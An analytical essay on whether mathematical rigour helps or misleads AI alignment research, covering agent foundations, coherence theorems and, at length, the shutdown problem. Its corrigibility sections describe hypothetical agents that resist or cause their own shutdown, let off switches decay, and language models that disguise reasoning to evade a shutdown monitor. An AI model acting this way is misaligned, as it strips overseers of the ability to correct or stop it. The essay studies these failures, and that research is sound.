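# Precision and relevance in AI alignment research: whether rigour leads researchers to the wrong questions

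## What precision, rigour and relevance mean in AI alignment research

AI alignment research is the technical work of getting AI systems to do what people want. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes the task as designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable systems so that "they produce all and only the outcomes their creators want". Alignment is one part of AI safety. Other parts are governance, preventing accidents with current products such as self-driving cars, and AI control, which tries to limit what a system can do.

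AI alignment researchers disagree about how much mathematical precision helps their work. Some prove theorems about idealised agents because they think looser arguments will not hold for machines smarter than the people who built them. Others think the preference for theorems has led talented researchers to spend years on questions whose answers nobody will use.

The disagreement is hard to settle because much of the research concerns systems that do not exist yet. The failures that most worry alignment researchers involve AI more capable than people, and a developer who waited for such a system before studying them might get no chance to correct a mistake. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes that nobody can experiment on such powerful agents, and that building one to learn from it would not be worth the danger. Altair also sees no use in experimenting on existing models, arguing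 that they do not display the phenomenon in question. A commenter on the post answered that humans and current models are both partly agent-like, that anyone can query the models cheaply, and that a theory with no consequences for either deserves little trust.

That is a good argument for running the experiments, but it doesn't settle which questions to study. A test on a present-day model reveals something about that model. Researchers still have to infer whether the same holds for a later, stronger model, and judge whether the property they tested was the right one to worry about. Bridge engineers who study the wrong load find out when the bridge sags, but alignment researchers may never notice a similar mistake, or may notice it too late.

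### The basic terms

Precision is how narrowly a statement specifies what would make it true or false. "The model gives the same answers to these 500 questions whether or not the user first states an opinion" is more precise than "The model is honest". Rigour is how completely someone has checked each step from assumptions to conclusion. A claim can be precise without being rigorous. A forecast of 14.2%, for example, is precise even if the forecaster arrived at it carelessly.

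Formalisation is the replacement of an everyday concept or claim with a mathematical definition or statement. It usually adds precision, and it makes one sort of rigour possible, namely proof. Relevance is how much the answer to a question would change what people should do to make real AI systems safe. Tractability is how likely a given effort is to make progress on a question. (Rice and Manheim keep the phrase "precise theory" for something stricter: a theory exact enough to support at least two further levels of abstraction, a level being a layer of description or construction that takes the results of the layer below as given.)

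A claim can be precise without being relevant, as an example in John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) shows. Engineers fear that a secure device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design it until the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones. An adversary then recovers information from the radio signal with more elaborate statistics. To see how this is possible, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is Y = X². The covariance is E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0, so the correlation is exactly zero. Yet anyone who observes Y = 0 knows that X = 0, and the leak carries about 0.92 bits of the 1.58 bits in X. The engineers' claim was exact and true, but it had little bearing on whether the device was secure. Wentworth draws a conclusion favourable to mathematics, since the remedy is a better exact concept, mutual information,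 which is zero only when an observer can learn nothing about the internal signal from the leaked one.

A vague claim can matter a great deal. Wentworth also warns that an AI trained on human judgements of good and bad will learn to produce what looks good to people, even when it isn't. Nobody has defined "good" here or said how large the difference would have to be, but if the warning is correct, it matters for any developer who trains models on human ratings. The alignment researcher adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, argues that most of the field's big insights and arguments came from thinking at this less formal level. This is one participant's impression and isn't based on a count, but Wentworth's warning is consistent with it.

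Precise claims can also rest on weak inferences. Suppose an AI system scores 95% on a test of mathematical reasoning, and its developer concludes that it matches the median professional mathematician. Both statements are fairly exact, but the inference from the first to the second is weak. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, discuss a similar case, where the same benchmark result might support the claim that a system answers textbook questions in linear algebra accurately, or the far larger claim that it reasons at the level of a human expert. To justify the larger claim, researchers have to establish what "expert-level reasoning" is and whether the benchmark measures it. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the model may have seen the test questions in training, or it may have learned a shortcut, like the image classifiers that recognised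 cows far better on grass than on a beach.

### Kinds of rigour

In the alignment dispute, "rigour" mostly means proof. Olteanu and colleagues, who distinguish six kinds of rigour, think AI researchers in general define it too narrowly, as the correct use of mathematical, statistical or computational methods. The right-hand column of the table applies each kind to an invented case, in which a researcher has proved a theorem about an ideally rational agent and wants to draw a lesson from it for real AI systems.

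| Kind of rigour | What it concerns | The researcher's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Background knowledge behind the choice of problem | Is there reason to expect future systems to resemble ideal agents? |
| Normative | Norms and values that shape the work | Does the field prize theorems for their use or their elegance? |
| Conceptual | The concepts under study | Does "agent" in the theorem mean the thing people are afraid of? |
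| Methodological | The methods and their use | Is the proof correct? |
| Reporting | Presentation of the findings | Does the summary mention the assumptions that the proof needs? |
| Interpretative | Inferences from the findings | Does the theorem support the lesson about real systems? |

A correct proof or a well-run experiment satisfies the methodological row but leaves the other five open. Olteanu and colleagues place well-run experiments in that row.

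Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines rigour more loosely, as the disciplined use of methods and standards that support a field's aims, and divides it into three kinds. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms and frameworks. Epistemic rigour is the establishment of scientific knowledge, whether by proof or by controlled experiment. (Olteanu and colleagues use "epistemic" differently, for what a researcher takes for granted before starting.) Operational rigour is reliable performance in practice. On Nguyen's account, deep learning has advanced mainly through operational rigour, because engineers can optimise a system against a benchmark without knowing why it works. Nguyen thinks that in alignment the understanding has to come first, because a developer has to know what a powerful system will not do, including in conditions unlike its training, and good benchmark scores do not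 supply that knowledge. This argument is philosophical and no measurement backs it, but it explains how someone can accept that deep learning succeeded without much theory and still want theory for alignment.

The wider sense of rigour also changes the complaint against it. If researchers can choose a problem rigorously or sloppily, then a pointless theorem is a failure of rigour, and the complaint has to be that methodological rigour crowds out the other kinds. Critics could then ask for more rigour of the neglected kinds, a remedy that critics of formal work do not always consider. If rigour means only checking each step from given assumptions, the complaint stands as the critics make it.

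### Agent foundations and the parties to the dispute

Much of the argument has been about agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how ideal ones would reason, choose and change themselves. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists decision theory, bounded rationality and embedded agency among its topics. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

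The best-known programme of this sort is highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed and mainly pursued. Traditional formal models assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and interacts with the world only through fixed input and output channels. A real machine has limited computing time and runs on hardware that it might alter, so HRAD researchers look for models that don't need these assumptions. One problem they study is logical uncertainty, or how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Another, the problem of counterfactuals, is what it means to ask what would happen if an agent acted differently, when its action already follows from a program that it can read.

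How any of this would make AI safe was long unclear, even to people arguing about it. Rice and Manheim sorted the published and informal debate into four separate cases for the programme:

- Incidental utility: the work sheds light on some safety problems, with no claim that it matters more than other research.
- Deconfusion: researchers who are muddled about agency cannot align a powerful agent, so they must first make the questions clear enough to think about, whether or not the effort ends in mathematics.
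- Precise specification: the work will yield a theory exact enough to build at least one advanced system that people understand from the ground up.
- Prediction: the theory will let people foresee roughly how an arbitrary agent behaves, even one with opaque workings.

The cases toward the end of that list are much more demanding. Specification requires one understandable system to exist, while prediction has to work for all systems. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics appeared to attribute it to MIRI. Wentworth, who was not at MIRI, did hold that view. In a comment on adamShimi's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said that HRAD had always been about deconfusion and conceded that MIRI had done a terrible job of conveying this. Showing that nobody will ever write down a perfect agent therefore doesn't refute Bensinger's case for HRAD as deconfusion.

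MIRI's HRAD researchers are at one end of the dispute, along with those who carried on agent foundations in a similar spirit, including Altair and Wentworth. Researchers who study and adjust present-day machine learning systems are at the other. According to adamShimi, MIRI was nearly the whole field around 2014, but by 2021 applied work far exceeded conceptual work in people, publications and prestige. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reports that the post-training teams at most AI companies work on improving models by optimising their output, which shows how established the applied side has become. Many people hold positions in between. adamShimi defends conceptual research but denies that it must be mathematical. Bensinger himself wrote in 2021 that aligning current methods and writing down a perfect design from scratch both looked doomed to him, compared with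 approaches that do neither. Altair runs no experiments but welcomes them in other parts of AI safety, where the questions are different.

### Three claims that the debate runs together

Three claims are in dispute: that precision helps researchers find out what is true, that the demand for precision causes them to choose worse questions, and that they can avoid this effect while keeping the precision. A person can consistently accept all three, but many arguments mistakenly treat evidence for one as evidence about another. For example, a flawless proof doesn't show that its author picked a good problem, nor does a large number of unused theorems show that proofs mislead researchers.

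The charge that rigour leads researchers to the wrong questions is the hardest to establish because it is causal. Under Altair's post, the commenter who wanted experiments said that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people hear only about the exceptions. Another commenter replied that most experiments are discarded too. If both are right, counting the failures of only one approach proves nothing. Testing the charge would require comparing the questions researchers chose with those they would have chosen had they cared less about exactness, which nobody can observe directly. Whether the effect is avoidable depends on its cause. Funders and reviewers could change a habit of rewarding theorems, but they could do much less if the important questions are inherently hard to state exactly.

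A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters to distinguish these claims. Let a project's value be the chance that its answer is right times the chance that its question matters. A formal project with a 95% chance of being right, on a question with a 5% chance of mattering, scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. An informal project with chances of 60% and 30% scores 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, nearly four times as much. Further checking could raise the formal project's score only to 0.05, even if it made the answer certain. The formal project would need a question with about a 19% chance of mattering to match the informal one.

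The outcome depends on the invented numbers, and a defender of precision would first dispute the 0.60. Suppose the informal argument has ten steps, all of them necessary and each independently 80% likely to hold. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, and the project's worth falls to 0.03, below that of its formal rival. The calculation also ignores tractability, because it assumes that both projects produce an answer, and it treats a wrong answer to an important question as worthless when it could be harmful.

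Defenders of formal work say that precision makes researchers more likely to be right. Many also think it makes their work more relevant, because people who are confused about a subject cannot tell which of its questions matter. Bensinger compares them to someone who does not know whether chess is computable and is therefore badly placed to design a good chess program. How much precision can help depends partly on whether intelligence has a simple and powerful theory. Richard Ngo named the view that it does "realism about rationality".

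Critics say that precision lowers the chance that the question matters, because the questions that people can state exactly are a poor sample of the important ones. adamShimi adds that a formal model seems so much more serious than the fuzzy intuition behind it that researchers forget which of the two they cared about. Some critics also dispute the 0.95, which applies only to the theorem. The commenter under Altair's post objected that mathematics makes a claim seem certain before anyone knows whether the model fits the problem. Researchers can count a poor fit against either factor and get the same product, as long as they don't count it against both.

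A third group attributes the damage to streetlighting, which means working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, even though the important problem lies elsewhere. Olteanu and colleagues describe something similar in mainstream AI research, where people often choose work because a dataset or tool is already available. For this group, the project with a 95% chance of being right and a 5% chance of mattering could as easily be a benchmark study as a theorem.

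## The case that formal precision is needed to get at the truth

Defenders of formal work on alignment mostly accept that their theorems describe unrealistic agents. They think more realistic work can't help yet because the field is too confused about its own questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, expressed this view in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). Its characters live in a world with aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. Beth, whose institute stands for MIRI, worries that a rocket aimed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso, a sceptic, would point the nose at the Moon and let the pilot steer.

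Beth's institute studies how to fire an ideal cannonball on a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it circles the planet forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon, and Beth agrees. But she argues that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She works on cannonballs because gunners have already developed the mathematics for them, whereas her colleagues can't even prove that a realistic rocket, with air resistance and changing acceleration, won't fly round the Earth in a square.

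The dialogue makes the position easy to grasp, but it is weak evidence that alignment resembles rocketry before Newton. Yudkowsky picked a case where the reader already knows that the mathematics exists and is needed to reach the Moon, so the arguments for precision must be convincing without the analogy.

### Knowing what the question is

One argument for formal precision is that researchers without exact concepts do not know what they are asking. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, MIRI's account of its plans, illustrates deconfusion with the idea of infinity. When he was ten, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about this. By twenty, Soares was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others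 worked out after 1700. Similarly, Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey what he understood about electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later put into three lines that any physicist could use.

Soares finds a similar confusion in alignment. Many people feel that a program like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, could never try to take over the world, however fast its computer, because it reasons only about a board. So some dangers seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is unclear what counts as doing so. It can't require a correct picture of the universe, since hunter-gatherers who believed in forest spirits reasoned about the real world perfectly well. Perhaps the system must contain a small model of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's model of the forest qualifies and a model of a chessboard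 doesn't. Soares has no answer, and concludes that nobody can yet state this part of the alignment problem precisely.

This is a good argument for clarity. It supports mathematics only if mathematics is the best way to become clear, and several of Soares's own examples of progress involve no mathematics. Richard Ngo was enthusiastic about deconfusion but doubted that precise technical research was the way to get it, and wanted more cognitive science and less logic. He was commenting on riceissa's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), the post that grew into Rice and Manheim's paper.

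### Letting other people find the mistake

Beth also complains about proposals that nobody can refute. If one engineer says a design will do Z in a certain situation, another can work through the case and reply that it will do W, and the first can then repair the design. Some engineers instead bring Beth an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders, and when she explains why the rocket might miss, they answer that theirs won't. Their plans are too vague for anyone to prove them wrong, so nobody learns anything from the exchange.

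Soares counts the suggestion that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI among the confused things people said about AI risk in 1998. A sceptic can reply that a clever machine would stop them, and an optimist can answer that the designers should build a machine that doesn't mind being unplugged. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wrote the optimist's answer down as mathematics and found that it fails, even though it sounds like a solution in words.

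### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. As a small test case they gave an agent a shutdown button and asked for a utility function, a rule assigning a number to each outcome, under which the agent that maximises its expected score would:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- have no incentive to prevent the press;
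- have no incentive to cause the press;
- build new agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise pursue its original goal.

In their model, the agent acts once, learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Suppose the agent values finishing its task at 10 and shutting down on command at 4, and the programmers are as likely to press the button as not. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects (10 + 4)/2 = 7. If it gives up 1 to make sure nobody can press the button, it gets 9. It would make this trade whenever the chance of a press was above one in six.

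Making shutdown more attractive can produce the opposite fault. If shutting down is worth 15, the agent expects 12.5 by default and does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues prove that any manipulation of either kind becomes worthwhile if the value assigned to shutdown is low enough or high enough.

The natural remedy is to make the two outcomes equal. The 2015 paper examines a version of a technique by its co-author Stuart Armstrong, utility indifference, which adds a correction to the shutdown payoff:

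correction = (expected task value if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown value if somebody does)

Here the correction is 10 − 4 = 6. The agent now gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Interfering would reduce that by 1, to 9, so the agent no longer has a motive to resist.

Now suppose the agent can keep the button working by giving up 1 point. In the paper's example, the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and can take a little extra trouble to make the machines stop safely on command. If it doesn't, a shutdown would go very badly, with a score of −1,000 in the table. The designers' formula recalculates the correction for each choice.

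| Agent's choice | Task value if nobody presses | Shutdown value if somebody does | Correction | What the agent gets either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 1 to keep the button working | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Spend nothing | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent spends nothing, and would do the same however small the saving and however terrible the shutdown, because the compensation always makes up the loss. That compensation removes the agent's reason to fight the button, but also its reason to look after the button.

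The correction can also fail in a stranger way, by giving the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose that the agent's goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected task value given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 after a press as well, so it builds the arm. An agent like this would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down after every outcome except the best one.

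The exercise also revealed a conflict among the requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a pure task-maximiser until someone presses the button cannot also give up task value to keep itself correctable. Soares and colleagues did not know how much task value it ought to give up. It should not put correctability above everything else, because it might then spend its resources checking its off switch over and over.

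Still, the proofs contributed rather little to exposing the mistake. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives much the same results from casino games with boxes of money, and describes them as straightforward consequences of maximising expected value. Writing down the payoffs exposed the mistake, and that takes precision more than rigour. The 2015 paper also argues, purely in words, against the simplest alternative, a penalty for deceiving the programmers. It argues that an agent that gains from deception will look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. This argument seems about as strong as the theorems.

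### What formal work has added since 2025

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, October 2025) proposes a way to remove entirely an agent's incentive to resist shutdown or a change of goal. The agent can refuse any such request without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking one. The reward for each action is the value it would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent also considers only the immediate reward, so it has no motive to protect its goal for later use.

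In the example above, going straight to the task was originally worth 10 if the agent refused shutdown and 7 if it accepted, while blocking the button was worth 9. After the transformation, going straight is worth 10 with refusal and slightly more with acceptance, so the agent works normally and lets people stop it. Hudson proves that this works for any agent that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake, and that it doesn't reduce performance under a stated condition. Hudson also reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid-based simulations. In a test on language models, prompt instructions alone greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down by a monitor.

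The proposal meets four of the five requirements from 2015, and an extension deals with new agents. The proposal doesn't obviously solve the maintenance problem. Under the basic formula, spending 1 on the button is still worth about 9 and spending nothing is worth about 10, and Hudson's definition of corrigibility doesn't require the agent to maintain the channel people use to correct it.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements across a class of situations in which the agent can shut down for a payoff of zero, tamper with its own reward, and receive reward for outcomes that people consider catastrophic. Nayebi instead uses five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the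 task. Nayebi sets the weights so that task value cannot outweigh the safety objectives, and proves that in a one-round game the best policy defers and leaves the switch alone.

Nayebi's formulas also illustrate Beth's point about finding mistakes. The one-round objective for the switch penalises any change in the estimated chance that it works. This protects a working switch, but in a setting with repairs, the same formula would also penalise an agent for mending a broken one. Soares and colleagues wanted agents to mend broken safety equipment. The theorem stands because the one-round game includes no repairs, and a reader can see the limitation from the formula alone.

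Formalising has also exposed hidden assumptions in optimistic results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017. In it, an agent unsure of its true objective has reason to leave its off switch working, because a person's decision to use it is evidence that carrying on would be a mistake. Nayebi reports that Garber and colleagues studied a version in which the person and the agent each see only part of the situation. In that version, giving the person more information can make the agent less willing to wait for permission, an effect that is not apparent from the informal argument.

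Researchers still disagree about what they are trying to build. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares the 2015 requirements with those of the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants agents that shut down when someone presses the button and don't try to prevent or cause the press. The paper drops the ban on causing a press, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. It also replaces the button with any request to shut down, and requires good behaviour only in specified circumstances. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. Progress over eleven years has been slow, but the disagreements are now much more specific than the argument about unplugging.

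### Systems that nobody can test yet

The argument from untestable systems starts with the way rough concepts fail under heavy optimisation. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth tells a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made tiny useless ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure which tracks what people want stops doing so once someone tries hard to maximise it. Wentworth's warning about AI that learns to look good depends on this law. In ordinary life, things that look good usually are good, so looking good seems a sound measure until a powerful system optimises for it.

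If Wentworth is right, a test on today's systems puts little pressure on a safety measure. A suitable theorem covers every system that meets its conditions, however capable. In the radio-leak example, zero mutual information protects against every adversary. Wentworth calls a definition that survives such pressure a "True Name", and wants True Names for optimisation, goals and corrigibility, among other things. Soares makes a related point about evolution, which selected hard for reproduction but produced people who use birth control. A developer could likewise build a powerful AI by trial and error without understanding what the AI was aiming at.

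Wentworth concedes that people sometimes get by without True Names. Competition and reputation ensured that shops sold decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets, and the one-time pad, a method of encryption, seemed obviously secure before anyone proved that it was. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times. Wentworth worries that someone without the exact concept can't tell which situation they are in until it is too late.

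Altair, who runs no experiments, gives a further reason for this in *Agent foundations*. Chemists observe how matter behaves and look for the underlying laws. Altair argues that AI researchers already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what will result from them, such as what fraction of systems will seek power and resources whatever their final goals. More observations wouldn't help, just as they wouldn't settle a conjecture whose truth already follows from the axioms. Altair compares the work to Alan Turing's on computability. Turing had real machines in mind, but Altair suspects he didn't get past any obstacle by experiment.

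The comparison works only if agency, like computation, has a neat mathematical core. Altair is confident that it does but admits that researchers don't yet know which mathematical objects are right. Altair's other examples are less helpful. Cosmologists could not rerun the Big Bang, and nuclear physicists got their first reactors and bombs mostly right at the first attempt, but both groups had plenty of measurements to build their theories on. Wentworth also differs from Altair here, since he requires a True Name to pass an empirical test as well as a mathematical one.

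### The objection that a proof holds only for its model

A theorem about an ideal agent doesn't necessarily apply to machines that don't resemble it. The shutdown results, for example, assume an agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function, and a trained language model may not be such an agent. *The Veto Variable* describes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea that training may make corrigibility stable if it rewards deference and punishes avoiding shutdown. The 2015 model by Soares and colleagues doesn't include training, so its theorems can't rule this out. They themselves expected the eventual account of corrigibility to look nothing like their framework.

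Beth answers that she never hoped for certainty. She thinks engineers who can prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum may be able to get there in practice by adding steering jets, but she puts the chance at roughly zero if they can't explain why it should work even in a vacuum. She adds that a design that fails on paper won't work in the real world, because wind and friction don't make the journey easier.

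That last point is persuasive about rockets but less so about AI. It works when the simplified problem leaves out only difficulties, but a simplified problem can also leave out something that would have helped, and training might be an example. So when a scheme fails in the model, as utility indifference did, that is a good reason to distrust that scheme but a weaker reason to think that no scheme will work.

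David Manheim offers a better defence in a comment on riceissa's post. An exact theory is useful even when it is wrong, because people can calculate how far reality departs from it and how much they lose as a result. Economists keep the model of the rational agent partly for this reason. Nayebi, for example, proves that if the learned objectives and the agent's planning are slightly wrong, the probability of a safety failure stays below a multiple of the error. But the one-round version assumes a limit on the error in every possible history, including those unlike anything in the training data. No finite set of tests can establish that limit, so the theorem leaves the problem of untested situations unsolved.

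The value of a proof therefore depends on how much of the argument it covers. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who also commented on riceissa's post, distinguishes three grades of result. Plan A consists of a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm satisfies the definition. In place of the proof, Kosoy would also accept a solid base of theory and evidence like the one behind modern cryptography. Plan A would establish that the deployed system is aligned in the defined sense, but people would still have to check that the definition captures what they want and that the proof's assumptions hold.

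Under Plan B, the proof applies only to an idealised algorithm that is too slow to use, and informal arguments and experiments suggest that the practical one is equally safe. Kosoy compares this with Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method that provably finds the best actions under certain conditions. Deep Q-learning, which copies its design using a neural network, had no such known guarantee when Kosoy wrote in 2020. A Plan B result would establish that alignment in the defined sense is possible and give engineers something to imitate, but it would not show that the imitation is safe.

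Plan C has rigorous models of every way the system could fail, and informal and experimental reasons to think that a given algorithm avoids them, but no proof of alignment. Kosoy compares these models to the VC dimension, which measures how varied a set of patterns a learning system can fit. Engineers can rarely calculate it for a real network, but it helps them reason about when a system will memorise its training data instead of learning from it. Developers using Plan C would know which failures to look for, and the plan's reliability would depend on whether the list of failures was complete.

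Kosoy thinks a sane civilisation would not build human-level AI until it had Plan A. In our civilisation, she would use the best plan available when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. She thinks a theory that predicts the behaviour of any possible agent is too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable. Nayebi proves a similar result, that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible after someone has tampered with it.

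Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and critic of HRAD, was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans than about MIRI's work, because each plan concerns the system that people will eventually build. He could not see how HRAD contributed directly to any of the plans. Kosoy replied that some of the problems HRAD studies come up in her own research. For example, an AI system that learns what a user wants has to translate what the user knows into its own point of view, and she thinks this requires an account of counterfactuals.

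## The case that precision leads researchers to the wrong questions

Some critics of HRAD go further than Shah and blame the demand for precision itself. They think it leads researchers to choose less important questions than they otherwise would. But under looser standards, the same people might have chosen the same topics, or written vague essays about equally useless ones.

The post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that alignment researchers have concentrated on AI systems that consistently maximise a utility function, although no human or animal behaves that way and deep learning seems unlikely to produce a system that does. It calls this focus a likely mistake that "set the field back a bit", and predicts that most of the resulting work, including decision theory, will be useless for aligning powerful systems.

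### How precision could change the questions

Researchers may drop questions that they can't yet formalise. The commenter who criticised Altair's *Agent foundations* thought the most important question might be how far people and AI models resemble agents at all, since they seem to in some respects but not in others. The answer is likely to be a messy list, which is of little use to a researcher who wants theorems. Showing that precision caused the omission would require comparing the worries researchers started with and the work they went on to do. If precision was the cause, the neglected questions should be the ones that were hardest to define, even where the questions researchers pursued were no more important and no easier to make progress on. None of these critics offers such a comparison.

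A formal concept can also replace the one that researchers began with. They might start by asking whether an AI will pursue goals, define pursuing a goal as maximising a utility function, and then keep using the word "goal" for what they have defined. This would show if they drew conclusions about goals in the ordinary sense from theorems about goals in the defined sense, without noticing cases where the two differ.

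A proof can make people too confident in a claim it doesn't prove. Altair's critic gives an example from computer science, where researchers usually treat a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time as a sign that it is practical. But if the running time is 10⁵⁰ × n², the algorithm will never finish in practice, even on a tiny input. To test for this effect in alignment, someone could show researchers an argument about AI risk with and without a theorem that has no bearing on its conclusion, and measure any unwarranted confidence the theorem adds.

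In 2019, Chris Leong raised another worry, that researchers who have finished a model become prone to confirmation bias. Someone who has spent a year building a model will easily find cases that fit it, and may treat the others as details to work out later. People do this with informal ideas too, so critics would need to show that researchers faced with the same counterexamples hold on to a mathematical model longer than a comparable verbal one. Altair's critic accuses Wentworth of something similar. Wentworth claims to have a model of agents that resolved his own most pressing confusions about human values, and the critic says many forum users have explained in detail why it can't be right. That is one side's account, and Wentworth may find the counterexamples unconvincing.

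Finally, formal work may attract people who would do more good elsewhere. In a 2021 comment, adamShimi complained that MIRI's older research drew in a certain kind of newcomer because it was the most formal part of the field, though it left out most of what mattered. He had mentored three people who believed they needed much more mathematics before they could do anything relevant, and he had to talk them out of it. He later added a note that the comment expressed impressions and frustrations, and Bensinger objected that some of its claims about MIRI were false. Three people are too few to show a general effect. Better evidence would come from comparing the careers of similar mathematicians who happened to encounter different research programmes first. The effect can't have been huge, though, since by adamShimi's own account applied work far outweighed conceptual work by 2021.

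### What the coherence theorems prove

The clearest case of a formal concept replacing an ordinary one is the argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals because they will be coherent, meaning roughly that their preferences fit together. The argument starts from incoherent preferences. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred fruit. If they start with an apple, they will pay to swap it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and will end up with an apple again and three pennies fewer.

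A superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't make such mistakes, and mathematicians have proved that an agent with suitably consistent preferences maximises expected utility. Many people also think utility maximisers are dangerous, because acquiring resources and resisting shutdown would help with almost any goal. So mathematics seems to show that superintelligent AI will be dangerous by default.

The usual theorem is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it requires preferences to satisfy four axioms:

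- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the rest of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another mixture is worse.

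An agent that satisfies all four conditions behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number and always chose the lottery with the highest average. Shah later described the theorem as a way of writing down choices compactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, but ten numbers are enough to record the agent's choice in every pair and between any two lotteries over those outcomes. The theorem does not specify what the numbers should be.

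Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed how little this rules out. Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch. Now define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

U(h) = 1 if h is the history that the robot's twitching produces, and 0 for every other history

The robot gets the highest possible score, 1, so it maximises utility. Nobody can exploit it, because its utility doesn't depend on anything a trader could take. The same reasoning applies to an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter A, and to one that follows a list of random instructions. Shah therefore calls the requirement to look like a utility maximiser a "vacuous constraint". The theorem alone doesn't establish whether real AI systems will pursue goals.

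Shah's original formula gave the robot a point for every step at which it did what its program dictated. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper using the construction spotted a gap in the formula. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for ten moves, and it can spend one move plugging itself in to get ten more. If it only twitches, it scores 10. If it twitches nine times, plugs itself in and twitches ten more times, it scores 19. So a robot that maximised the original formula would look after its power supply, which is the sort of behaviour that worries people about AI. The version above avoids the problem because any departure from twitching scores 0.

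The trick also requires assigning utility to whole histories. If utility depended only on the state of the world at one moment, swapping fruit in a circle would be pure waste. But people often care how a result came about. For example, a candidate who wants to win an election fairly cares about more than who holds office afterwards. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI would care only about the state of the world at one moment.

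The original argument is tempting because a person who "maximises" something, in ordinary speech, is trying to get it, whereas in the theorem the word means only that a suitable set of numbers exists. Shah checks the inference by considering a world without chance, which the AI could predict perfectly. The axioms would then require little more than transitivity, and it would be very odd if transitivity alone implied that an AI would kill everyone.

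### The defenders' reply

Defenders mostly accept that the twitching robot maximises a utility function. One critical reviewer of Shah's post said that Yudkowsky had instead meant that if an agent is goal-directed, utility maximisation is the right way to model it. The reviewer thought the robot showed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions are a poor basis for studying goals, so researchers should look for better ones. Wentworth drew the same lesson from correlation and mutual information. It depends on there being a neat theory to find, as Ngo's realists about rationality believe. Shah replied that it doesn't much matter whether anyone intended the stronger claim, because readers were inferring it.

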